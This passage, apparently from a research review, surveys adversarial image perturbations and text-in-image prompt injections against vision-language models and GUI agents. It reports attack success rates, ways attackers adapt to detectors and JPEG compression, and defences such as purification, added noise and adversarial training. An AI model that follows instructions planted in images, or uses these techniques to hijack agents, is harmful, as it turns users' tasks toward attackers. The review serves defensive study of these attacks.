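| BLIP2-T5 | 51/255 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5 | None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| InstructBLIP | 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 51/255 | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

Raising the perturbation limit from 20/255 to 51/255 made the attack more effective and the pictures worse, but removing the limit made the pictures look better again. Any picture allowed under the 51/255 limit is also allowed without one, so the improvement must come from how the search for a perturbation proceeded. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that no single limit suits a whole picture, because a change that texture would hide is obvious on a flat surface.

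At a budget of 51/255, the SSIM was 0.80 for one model and 0.64 for the other, even though the images came from the same collection and both models used the same image size. The budget alone therefore doesn't determine the SSIM. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, since the papers may also use different images, image sizes and SSIM settings. If one study reports a higher SSIM than another, its attack may be harder to see, or its images may have more texture.

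The same study shows that an attack can become more effective and less visible at once. With no pixel limit, an attack on the first layer of BLIP2-T5's visual encoder still let the model find the object in 26.0% of pictures, with a poor SSIM of 0.488. When the attack targeted the first 24 layers, the model found the object in only 6.1% of pictures, and the SSIM rose to 0.893. On InstructBLIP, the same change also improved image quality, but the share of pictures in which the model found the object rose from 6.0% to 10.5%.

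### What people notice

Quality scores only estimate what a person would see. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested what people see directly, with 330 participants recruited online. Participants first saw a clean photograph and one perturbed at 8/255, then a second pair with a perturbation of only 1/255, to show how difficult the task could be. Each person then judged 50 images, made up of one clean version and four versions perturbed at different budgets for each of ten bird photographs.

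The study also measured how well classifiers identified the birds in attacked pictures, including an ordinary classifier and one trained on such pictures to make it more resistant. The table shows these results beside the human ones, along with the lowest PSNR that each budget allows.

| Budget | Lowest PSNR | Ordinary classifier correct | Resistant classifier correct | People who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
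| None | – | 73.7% | 52.3% | – |
| 1/255 | 48 dB | 0.2% | 42.7% | Very few |
| 2/255 | 42 dB | 0.0% | 33.7% | A minority |
| 4/255 | 36 dB | 0.0% | 19.6% | A majority |
| 8/255 | 30 dB | 0.0% | 5.0% | Over 80% |

People notice larger perturbations more often, but an attacker may not need a larger one. A change of 1/255, which almost everyone missed, made the ordinary classifier fail on nearly every bird. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations are more dangerous because a human operator has little chance of spotting the cause of the error.

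To bring the resistant classifier's accuracy below 20%, the attacker needed a perturbation of 4/255, which most people could see. Making a model harder to fool can therefore make successful attacks easier to notice, though here it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 21 percentage points.

Four fifths of the pictures in the survey were perturbed, and a participant who flagged every picture would have caught every attack. People don't seem to have done this, because they missed almost all the pictures perturbed at 1/255. Those pictures look nearly identical to clean ones, so people probably flagged few clean ones too.

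However, the 80% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. The participants had seen examples, knew that perturbations were present and had no other task. Someone who has asked an agent to book a hotel is unlikely to check each photograph on the page for noise. But the test used photographs of birds, and the same amount of noise might be easier to see on a plain interface.

Many attacks on VLMs use budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, well within the range that these participants could detect. Calling such attacks invisible is therefore too strong, though they often go unnoticed because people aren't looking for them.

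### Detector scores can rise or fall

A larger budget can make attacked images easier or harder for an automatic detector to flag, depending on what the detector measures. Yun and colleagues tested their layer-inconsistency detector on CIFAR-10 with budgets from about 3/255 to 26/255. As the budget grew, the recovery score, which compares the classifier's layers, generally got better at separating attacked images from clean ones, but the prediction score, which measures how easily the answer changes, often got worse.

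The combined score generally improved, though the pattern varied across the four attacks tested. Yun and colleagues trained their detectors only briefly to save time, so the trends are more informative than the exact scores.

They don't explain why the prediction score falls, but it may be because a larger budget lets the attacker push the picture further into the wrong category. The classifier would then keep its wrong answer when the picture shifts slightly, as it would keep a right one. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the attacks that feature squeezing missed.

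Whether a larger perturbation is easier to flag may depend on what the detector measures. A larger perturbation should give a clearer signal to a detector that measures how far the image has pushed the model from its normal internal state. But if the detector relies on attacks being fragile, a larger and sturdier perturbation may look more like a clean image.

Even the combined score loses its advantage when the attacker knows about the detector. Yun and colleagues tested this with a detector that flagged 5% of clean images. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier still gave the right answer or the detector flagged the image. The system stopped 75.4% of attacks at a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 3/255) and 33.7% at 8/255. BEYOND, another detector, which uses a separate large vision model, dropped from 88.4% to 13.8%.

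An attacker who plans for the detector has to fool the classifier and keep the detector's score low at the same time. A larger perturbation budget leaves more room to do both. Increasing the budget can therefore help this attacker, even though it exposes one who is unaware of the detector.

### Easier to see, harder to remove

Larger perturbations also make purification harder. Purification alters an image to destroy any perturbation before the image reaches the model. MAPE does this with a neural network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. Liu and colleagues trained the network on attacks computed for ten classifiers so that it would also work against attacks computed for other classifiers.

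At a perturbation size of 8/255, MAPE works well against transfer attacks. In one test on CIFAR-10, the unprotected classifier got 9.9% of attacked pictures right, and MAPE raised this to 94.8%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95.8% to 95.4%. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 categories, MAPE raised accuracy under the same kind of attack from 1.7% to 70.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.9%.

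The researchers then varied the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 from 4/255 to 24/255 and compared MAPE with LDT, an earlier defence that learns how to transform images before classification. LDT's accuracy stayed above 80% at budgets below 12/255 but dropped sharply at higher ones. MAPE's accuracy held up until about 16/255, then also declined significantly. At 24/255, MAPE's average accuracy was about double LDT's, so LDT's must have been below 50%.

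In the bird study, people noticed most perturbations at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, so an attack strong enough to defeat either of these purifiers would probably be visible to anyone who looked for it. The comparison is rough because CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, while the bird photographs were 224 by 224.

Some of MAPE's decline may also come from its training, which used perturbations between 4/255 and 12/255. A budget of 24/255 is twice the largest of these. A version trained on larger perturbations might stay effective at higher budgets, but a strong enough perturbation will still hide details that no purifier can recover.

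When cleaning fails to remove an attack, a detector such as feature squeezing also has no change in the output to flag.

An operator could purify every picture to handle small perturbations, and separately flag any picture with an unusual amount of noise to handle large ones. The operator would have to test this on clean screenshots first, because purification could blur small text and a noise check could flag every page with a grainy photograph.

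This approach still misses attacks that are stronger because the attacker knows more about the model, not because the perturbation is larger. On Mini-ImageNet, Liu and colleagues ran the same 50-step attack with three levels of knowledge and a fixed budget of 8/255. With the MAPE defence, accuracy was 70.3% when the attacker used an unrelated classifier, 54.4% when the attacker had the training data and built similar copies of the model and its defence, and 0.1% when the attacker had full access to the actual model and defence. A noise check set to catch perturbations above 8/255 would flag none of these attacks.

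### Disrupting an answer without controlling it

A highly visible perturbation may still fail to give the attacker what they want. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) argue that many studies count an attack on a VLM as successful when it merely changes the answer, so they measured disruption and control separately. In their scenario, a user uploads a picture and asks an ordinary question about it, such as what it shows. The attacker wants the answer to include a particular message, such as a web address or a request for payment details.

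The study used seven messages and seven pictures, with perturbations of up to 16/255. It compared four open VLMs' answers on the clean and perturbed versions, 6,615 pairs in all.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| A text-comparison program found that the answer had changed | 66.4% |
| A language model judged the change substantial or complete | 46.6% |
| The answer contained any trace of the attacker's message | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
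| The answer contained the message word for word, or nearly | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The attack therefore changed answers nearly 90 times as often as it delivered even a trace of the message. The 66.4% is an average across four models. BLIP-2, which accounts for a third of the pairs, never changed its answers, while the other three models changed theirs in at least 99% of pairs.

The two lower rows rely on the judgement of one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and Lao checked its judgements against those of a second language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they call a human labeller. The two models agreed fairly well, and word-for-word matches are easy to verify, so the large gap between disruption and control is unlikely to be a judging error.

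The low success rate is specific to this attack. Liu and Lao used an existing general-purpose network to produce the noise, and they found that it partly erased the details of the message. But Aichberger and colleagues computed their patches directly for the models they attacked, and those patches delivered the attackers' exact text.

The noise was strong. The PSNR was about 25.2 dB, close to the 24 dB minimum for this budget, so a typical pixel changed by about 14 of the permitted 16 levels. A noise detector would be right to flag these images as tampered with, even those that had no effect on BLIP-2.

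But BLIP-2 can be fooled by perturbations made for it. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues computed perturbations for a version of BLIP-2, a budget of 20/255 was enough to hide the chosen object in about 69% of pictures. A visible perturbation may therefore strongly affect one model without affecting another, and we can't tell from the amount of noise which model the attacker targeted.

The few successes were concentrated in pictures that looked like screenshots or documents, where a VLM is already predisposed to find text to copy out. That makes them more worrying for screenshot agents than their number suggests. But the test used only seven pictures, so one or two unusual ones could have produced this pattern.

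Failed attacks may also be easier to notice from the model's answer. In an example from Liu and Lao, the description changes from a dog in a field to a collage of incoherent text fragments. A user who can see the dog would know something had gone wrong. The user would have less reason to suspect an answer that describes the dog correctly and then adds the attacker's web address.

A VLM could also protect its user by saying that the picture looks noisy and declining to answer. VisInject's scoring has no category for this, so such a reply would be counted like a confused description, as a changed answer with no trace of the message. The attack on confidence can't reveal this behaviour either, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues accepted only perturbations that left the answer unchanged. The other tests can't reveal it because their image classifiers can only output a category. Liu and Lao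 have published all 6,615 pairs of answers, so another researcher could count the changed answers in which the VLM objects to the noise.

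## Does more legible injected text get refused more often?

More legible injected text often gets refused more, because a model can't refuse a request it can't read. But clearer text also gives the model more chances to obey, so attacks can succeed more often even as refusals rise. Studies of openly harmful requests disagree about whether clear or degraded text works better. In the closest available test of agent hijacking on recent models, larger text mostly helped the attacker.

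### Reading and refusing

An attack that relies on words in an image has to meet two conditions. The model must be able to read the words, and it must not refuse to act on them. If r is the share of images it can read, and f is the share of those that it refuses, then roughly

success rate = r × (1 − f)

refusal rate = r × f

Suppose a model can read half of an attacker's images and refuses 60% of the ones it reads. The attack then succeeds 20% of the time and is refused 30% of the time. If the attacker makes the text clearer, so that the model reads 90% of the images and still refuses 60% of those, success rises to 36% and refusals rise to 54%. Clearer text would lower the success rate only if it also made the model refuse more than about 78% of the images it reads. A rise in refusals therefore doesn't mean that the attack has become less successful.

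### Success rates from 6 to 28 pixels

Researchers at Cisco published two studies of this in April 2026. The first, *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), used 1,000 prompts from a collection of harmful requests written to get past safety training. The researchers rendered each prompt as black text on a white image at twelve sizes and sent the images to four models with the instruction "Follow the instructions in the image". This is a jailbreak in the terms used above, because the user is asking for the harmful content and no innocent task competes with that request.

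The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded at some of these sizes. The last column gives the percentage for the same prompts sent as ordinary text.

| Model | 6px | 8px | 10px | 12px | 20px | 28px | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0 | 67.9 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 85.0 |
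| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 48.2 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The attack's success rate rose steeply up to about 10px, where the models begin to read reliably, and then levelled off. None of the four models was most vulnerable at the largest size. The success rate against Claude peaked at 10px and was about five points lower at 20px, as we would expect if Claude refused more once it could read the text easily.

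That drop is small, though. Balakrishnan and colleagues report a second set of results for undamaged 20px text in their blur and rotation tests, where Claude's rate is 18.0% instead of 16.4% and Qwen's is 43.4% instead of 48.2%. Results for what should be the same condition can therefore differ by almost five points, and Claude's drop from its peak may be only 3.6 points. The researchers also counted successes without separating refusals from other failures, so we can't tell from these results whether refusals caused the drop.

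The last column is stronger evidence against the idea that legibility provokes refusal. Ordinary text is fully legible, yet it worked about five times as often as the best images on GPT-4o and twice as often on Claude. This may be partly because some of the prompts contain strings computed to defeat safety training in text form. On GPT-4o, the success rate of these prompts fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images. But success also fell for ordinary jailbreak prompts, from 10.1% to 2.2%, so presenting a prompt as an image seems to have made GPT-4o more likely to refuse the request or less able to follow it.

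The scoring favored the attacker. GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own, and counted an attack as a success if the answer contained any information useful for the harmful purpose, even alongside warnings. The researchers also switched off the guardrails that the hosting service offers for the three commercial models. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how a deployed product would behave.

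### Can the distance between image and text serve as an alarm?

A measurement from the same study might serve as a detector. Balakrishnan and colleagues used models that, like CLIP, place images and text in the same vector space, and measured the distance d between each image and the text it contained. With both vectors scaled to length 1, d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. For one of these models, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6px to 1.090 at 28px, which corresponds to cosine similarity rising from about 0.20 to 0.41.

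Across the twelve sizes, shorter distances correlated with higher success rates on all four models, with coefficients from −0.71 to −0.93. In a blog post about the results, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest that security teams could use the distance to flag risky images using little compute.

The correlation mostly reflects whether the model can read the text at all. For Claude, leaving out the 6px and 8px results changes it from −0.73 to about +0.8, though much of that change depends on the single peak at 10px. So once Claude can read the text, a shorter distance no longer predicts more success.

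A defender would also have to know or transcribe the text before measuring an image's distance from it. A clear photograph of a recipe would presumably be close to its own text too, so a short distance shows that the text is legible, not that it is harmful. All 1,000 prompts in the study were harmful, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

### Making degraded text readable again

In the second study, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026), Balakrishnan and Mendapara started with text that the models struggled to read because it was tiny, rotated, heavily blurred, or damaged by blur, noise and low contrast together ("triple degradation"). Without using the models under attack, they computed a perturbation that moved each image's vector closer to the vector of the text it contained. They then compared the models' answers to 50 images before and after adding the perturbation.

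The table shows how many of the 50 images fell into each category, where Balakrishnan and Mendapara report the count. The last column includes misreadings and empty answers.

| Model and text | Successes | Refusals | Failures to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 6px | 0 → 1 | 10 → 28 | 35 → 10 |
| Mistral, triple degradation | 43 → 37 | 1 → 7 | – |
| Claude, rotated 90° | 0 → 11 | 27 → 19 | 13 → 8 |
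| Claude, heavy blur | 0 → 14 | – | 39 → 14 |
| GPT-4o, rotated 90° | 0 → 8 | 28 → – | 12 → 7 |
| Mistral, heavy blur | 26 → 36 | – | 20 → 5 |

GPT-4o's results at 6px are the clearest example of better legibility leading to refusal. The model stopped reporting that it couldn't read 25 of the images, but the attacker gained only one success, while refusals rose by 18. (Another six answers moved into a mixed category of misreadings and digressions.)

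However, among answers that did not report unreadable text, GPT-4o's refusal rate barely changed. It was 67% (10 of 15) before the change and 70% (28 of 40) afterwards. GPT-4o was probably just as likely to refuse these requests before, but could read fewer of them. In the formula, r rose while f stayed about the same, and f was so high that the attacker gained almost nothing.

Mistral's result on triple-degraded text is different because the attack was already working before the image was made more readable. Its success rate then fell from 86% to 74%, with six fewer successes and six more refusals. This is the only case in the study with published refusal counts where making the image more readable may have turned successful attacks into refusals.

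Claude showed the opposite pattern. On rotated text, its refusals fell by eight and successful attacks rose by eleven. Five fewer images failed to produce an answer, which could explain at most five of the new successes. Some of the other six were probably refusals that turned into harmful answers. Balakrishnan and Mendapara conclude that the perturbation can weaken a refusal as well as help the model read the text.

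On heavily blurred text, the attack success rate against Claude rose by 28 percentage points, the largest gain in the study. Claude's empty answers, which the researchers interpret as a failure to process the image, fell from 39 to 14. If that interpretation is right, better legibility exposed a weakness that the blur had hidden. Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a blog series on the two studies, contrasts this with GPT-4o, saying its safety training "holds firm" once the text is readable. But that description fits only GPT-4o's 6px result, because it gave eight harmful answers to rotated text.

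### How much could be chance?

Balakrishnan and Mendapara drew the 50 images from prompts that had worked as ordinary text on both GPT-4o and Claude but failed as degraded images on both. They kept the 50 prompts that most readily worked again as clear 20px text. Because of this selection, GPT-4o and Claude started at zero successes, and their rates could only stay the same or rise.

Mistral's and Qwen's rates had room to rise or fall. Across the five kinds of degradation, they rose in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five, with an average gain of less than three percentage points. Qwen's rate also fell from 76% to 64% on triple-degraded text, but the paper gives no refusal counts for it.

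Mistral's 12-point drop is a net change of six images out of 50. If six attacks stopped working and none started, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If eight stopped working and two started, the figure would be about 11%. Balakrishnan and Mendapara don't report how individual images changed, so either is possible. The drop is also one of the two largest among ten comparisons, and chance is more likely to produce a large change in at least one of ten comparisons than in a single one.

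A small net change in refusal rate can hide many changes in individual responses. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested whether models decline questions that a picture can't answer. Adding an instruction lowered one Qwen model's refusal rate by only 1.6 points, but 21.8% of its responses changed category, some from refusal to answer and others from answer to refusal.

Some answers also change when the same input is sent again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful text prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with different settings for randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received a different verdict at least once. Even at minimum randomness, 5% to 12% did over five runs. At such rates, several answers in a sample of 50 could change without any perturbation.

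For GPT-4o and Claude, the selection makes this worse, because the researchers picked images that had just failed, and some of those would probably have succeeded on a second attempt. The paper doesn't report a repeat run on the unaltered images, which a fair comparison would have included. Retrying alone could explain gains of a few images, but it can't easily explain Claude's 14 successes with heavy blur. In the larger study, Claude complied with heavily blurred text only 7 times in 1,000.

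Another objection is that greater legibility may not have caused the extra refusals. The perturbation also changed the look of the whole image, and models sometimes refuse more because of irrelevant image features. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, leaving the questions unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%. Replacing the blank image with a drawing of the same size raised Claude's rate by another 28 percentage points. One Gemini model's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one.

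Mistral may therefore have refused six more requests because the images looked noisier. Adding random noise of the same strength would help separate the two explanations, since it would change the images' appearance without making the text easier to read. A good test would follow Zhang and colleagues, who compared answers prompt by prompt and ran all versions in one session so that drift in the models' behaviour would not distort the comparison.

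### A study with a clearer peak

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026), published a month after the Cisco studies, provides better evidence that highly legible text can make an attack less likely to succeed. The researchers rendered 770 harmful queries as images at many levels of clarity and sent them to ten models. Illegible images failed because the models couldn't read them. Attacks succeeded most often at intermediate clarity, and the success rate fell to about that of ordinary text when the images were sharp.

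| Model | Success as ordinary text | Success at the most effective clarity | Characters read correctly there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3% | 69.7% | 96.7% |

The models could transcribe most of the words at the point where they were most likely to comply. The scoring was also more careful than Cisco's. Three language models judged every answer, and people decided the 4.1% of cases where the judges disagreed. The researchers checked 200 of the unanimous verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them.

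To look for the cause, Song and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful text from a model's internal vectors, then applied them to the vectors for images. The classifiers detected signs of harmful content in the early layers when the images were sharp, but only in later layers when the images were degraded yet readable. Song and colleagues suspect that deciphering the text takes up capacity that the model would otherwise use to judge whether the text is safe. The results show that detection is delayed, but not that the delay causes the model to comply.

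Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced opposite results in this study and in Cisco's. Ordinary text succeeded 46.6% of the time in Cisco's test, well above any image, but never succeeded in the test by Song and colleagues, where the best image did far better. The two tests used different prompts and definitions of success, and either difference could account for much of the gap. Moderate blur also slightly lowered success rates on all four models in Cisco's test. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) is closer to Song and colleagues on the effect of images, since rendering harmful instructions as images raised success in most of the scenarios it covers. So even for a single model, the most effective level of legibility for an attacker seems to depend on the request and its wording.

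### What the refusal responds to

Whether models refuse text in images appears to depend mainly on what the words say. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on images of harmful requests written as text and on pictures of harmful activities without the text. The accompanying neutral question asked for the steps of the activity shown. The models refused 62% to 100% of the written requests and 10% to 93% of the pictures, and every model refused the written requests more often.

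Li and colleagues also found small groups of neurons, 88 per model on average, that help produce refusals of harmful text. Disabling them substantially reduced refusals, but disabling the few they found for harmful pictures had no consistent effect. This fits the idea that once a model has read the text in an image, that text triggers a safety response learned from ordinary text.

The look of the text seems to matter much less. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) reports that VLMs transcribe text almost perfectly but largely fail to identify its font, size, colour or style. A model may therefore read a command at the edge of an invoice without registering that the lettering is tiny, which would make a person suspicious.

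Like the content filters discussed earlier, refusals based on content offer little protection against a request that looks harmless, however clearly the model reads it. Both Cisco studies used openly harmful requests, so we can learn little from their refusal counts about whether an agent would recognise that its instructions came from a stranger.

Refusal rates also depend on the user's question. When Li and colleagues paired the images of harmful text with unrelated, harmless questions, refusal rates fell to between 11% and 60%. One Qwen model went from refusing every image to refusing 10.6%. Some of the models may have ignored the text and answered the question, which does no harm but doesn't warn anyone about the text.

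### Larger text on newer models

The four models Cisco tested are no longer their developers' newest, and no one appears to have repeated the refusal counts on current models. The closest tests are in *Repeat-After-Me*, which covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those tests, the user asked an ordinary question about an image, which contained added text meant to make the model call a tool for the attacker. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at several text sizes. The default size fits the added sentence on one line.

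| Model | 8px | 12px | 16px | 24px | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 12 | 24 | 32 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 34 | 43 | 39 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 71 | 82 | 70 | 85 |

Larger text made the attack far more effective against Claude and GPT-5.5, with no sign that success peaked and then declined. The success rate on GPT-5.5 dipped at 24px, but only by four points. Gemini was vulnerable at every size. Contrast had a similar effect. As the text faded into the page, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to zero on Claude and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini.

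The default text size may have had an advantage if the attackers tuned their wording at that size and reused it at the others. The tests also count only successes, so refusals may have risen with text size too, as long as the models also read and obeyed more images.

Small or faint text may have failed in some cases even though the model could read it. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, read text at 2% opacity in every trial of the phone study, so Opus 4.7 could probably read at least some of the faint text that it did not obey. It may give less weight to barely visible words. If so, an attacker who wants to hijack Claude or GPT-5.5 this way would need text large and dark enough for a person looking at the image to see.

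## Which defences work without flagging the image?

Lightly compressing every picture stopped most perturbations in two of the three studies below that tried it. Accuracy fell by at most about five points where researchers measured it. Compression does little against instructions written in the image, because they stay readable. Checking the agent's proposed action works better when there is a definite fact to check, such as a price. Hardly any of these results come from tests in which the attacker planned for the defence.

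These defences treat every image the same way, so they don't have to identify the adversarial ones. This avoids false alarms, which can outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. But some of these defences make clean images a little harder for the model to read, and others delay actions for a check that sometimes blocks the correct one.

### Altering the image

Feature squeezing and JailGuard alter an image and check whether the model's answer changes. A defender can instead give the model only the altered image, which may be enough to undo a perturbation.

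*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) tested JPEG compression and Gaussian blur as defences on OS-Atlas and UGround, two open models that take a screenshot and a request and return the coordinates of a click. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The attacks used perturbations of up to 16/255, either to make the click miss the right element or to move it onto one the attacker chose.

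| Model and treatment | Clean screenshots correct | Attack made the click miss | Attack moved the click to its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, untreated | 84.2 | 75.1 | 44.9 |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.3 | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.8 | 20.9 | 3.1 |
| UGround, untreated | 88.3 | 72.9 | 62.7 |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.5 | 16.8 | 3.8 |
| UGround, blur | 87.7 | 13.1 | 2.3 |

The treatment itself probably causes some of the remaining misses. With no attack present, JPEG compression made OS-Atlas fail on at least 63 of the 1,071 tasks it had been getting right, or about 6%, which could account for nearly a third of the 19.6%. Ran and Zhao computed the perturbations without allowing for either treatment, and they caution that their results don't establish robustness against an attacker who does.

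They don't explain the loss of accuracy on clean screenshots, but small text is a likely cause. Along a row of pixels, their blur gives each pixel 45% of the weight and each of its two neighbours 27%. Suppose a small black letter has two vertical strokes, each one pixel wide, with a one-pixel white gap between them. After the blur, the strokes are 45% black and the gap is 55% black, so the two strokes merge. The same blur cuts random pixel noise to about 35% of its strength. It removes fine detail of every kind, and small lettering is mostly fine detail. JPEG compression also harms thin strokes, because it rounds off the fine patterns that sharp edges need.

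*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) found much less benefit from the same treatments. In its attack, PriceBlind, a merchant perturbs the picture of an expensive product by up to 8/255, so that an agent told to buy the cheapest item picks the expensive one. The attack succeeded in 82% of 200 simulated shopping scenarios. A stronger JPEG setting than Ran and Zhao's reduced the success rate only to 72%, and blur reduced it to 68%.

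Two differences between the studies may explain the gap. Qian and Kang computed their perturbation to survive random resizing, which probably also made it more robust to other changes. Their attack also had an easier target, because each scenario offered one expensive item and one cheap one, and an agent whose choice was merely disrupted might still pick the expensive one quite often. In MissClick, the typical target covered about 0.8% of the screen, so a stray click would almost never land there.

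An attacker can also plan for compression. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, attacked an image-editing agent built on an open Qwen model. Perturbations of up to 16/255 made the agent follow the attacker's instruction in 94.2% of cases, and JPEG compression cut this to 3.6%. When the researchers computed perturbations that JPEG would change as little as possible, success after compression rose to 8.0%. This was a mild form of planning, because they tried to preserve the pixels without computing how the model would respond to the compressed image.

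### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

A website could also add random noise to every picture users upload. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this defence against their own attack, Chameleon, in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. In their scenario, the attacker uploads one perturbed picture to a site where its position and the content around it keep changing. The attack succeeds only if the agent's answer exactly matches a command to visit the attacker's web address.

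Changing pages are a serious obstacle to attacks. Aichberger and colleagues' patches worked every time in the original tests at the deterministic setting, but the researchers' own version averaged only 6% to 11% success on changing pages, depending on the model. Chameleon averaged 17% to 50%, with a perturbation budget of 32/255, which is larger than in most attacks in this field.

The researchers then added random noise of up to 8/255 to uploaded pictures on simulated pages of RedNote, a Chinese social-media site. Chameleon's success rate fell from 60.75% to 11.84% for an agent built on LLaVA-1.5 and from 26.42% to 1.09% for one built on OS-Atlas. The strict scoring favours the defence, because one wrong character in the address counts as a failed attack.

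Zhang and colleagues object that the noise visibly degrades the pictures, which would matter on a site for photography or art. They show this with four photographs but don't measure it. The Chameleon attack can change each pixel four times as much as the noise does, but it degrades only one picture, whereas the defence adds noise to all of them.

An agent's developer could avoid that problem by adding noise only to the agent's copy of the screenshot, which people don't see. The drawback would then depend on how well the model works with noisy pictures.

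Diffusion purification adds noise to the image, which masks much of the adversarial perturbation. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then tries to remove the noise step by step and rebuild a plausible clean picture, using patterns it learned from ordinary pictures.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, argue that purification turns a perturbation into something close to random noise rather than removing it completely, and that a VLM can learn to tolerate this noise. They therefore combine purification with training on noisy images, and report that the combination greatly weakens attacks at several perturbation sizes.

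Purification also has drawbacks. Chang and colleagues note that diffusion methods are slow, and a screenshot agent would have to run one at every step. Rebuilding the image could also change its text. A network trained mostly on photographs might turn a smudged 8 into a crisp 3, with no sign in the rebuilt image that the digit was wrong. Larger perturbations may also survive purification, as they did with MAPE.

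### Training the model on noisy or attacked pictures

Wang and colleagues trained three VLMs on 6,467 examples, about a third of which taught safe responses to harmful requests. They added random noise to about 70% of the training images and adjusted only the visual encoder. Training took about three hours on one data-centre GPU.

They then tested the models on clean pictures and on pictures with fairly strong random noise. The usefulness score comes from MM-Vet, a general test of skills such as recognition, reading and mathematics. The toxicity figures are the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier rated as toxic, over 1,200 provocative prompts.

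| Model | Usefulness, clean | Usefulness, noisy | Toxic answers, clean | Toxic answers, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, before | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| InternVL2, after | 56.2 | 52.5 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, before | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, after | 30.3 | 29.8 | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, before | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 44.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, after | 26.9 | 27.3 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

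Toxic answers fell a great deal on noisy images and nearly as much on clean ones, so most of the improvement seems to come from the safety examples. The noise training probably explains why noise now makes less difference. This is clearest in MiniGPT-4, where noise used to add nine points to the toxicity rate and now adds half a point.

After the training, however, InternVL2 and LLaVA-1.5 were both slightly less useful on noisy pictures than before. A developer who wanted to add noise to screenshots would gain little from this training unless they valued the safety benefit itself.

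Adversarial training trains a model on computed perturbations instead of random noise. Robust-CLIP, for example, retrains CLIP's image encoder so that a perturbed picture gets nearly the same vector as the original. AdPO trains a VLM to prefer the right answer over the one an attack produces. Qian and Kang tested both against PriceBlind. Robust-CLIP lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 58%, and AdPO to 53%. Without an attack, the agent's accuracy was 96% with no defence, 93% with Robust-CLIP and 95% with AdPO. These losses of 3 points and 1 point are much smaller than the 21 points that the resistant classifier lost in the bird study.

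Qian and Kang suspect that robust encoders mainly resist large, arbitrary shifts in a picture's vector. PriceBlind instead moves an expensive product's vector towards those of ordinary cheap products, so the rest of the model still receives a vector like that of a normal picture.

In a preliminary test by Qian and Kang, the same attack succeeded only 39% to 52% of the time on three alternative encoders that had no special training against attacks. Using an encoder that the attacker hadn't prepared for therefore helped at least as much as robust training. They don't report recomputing the attack for Robust-CLIP or AdPO, so some of the protection those two gave may also have come from the attacker not having prepared for them. That part would disappear once an attacker had the new weights.

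### Suppressing visual tokens

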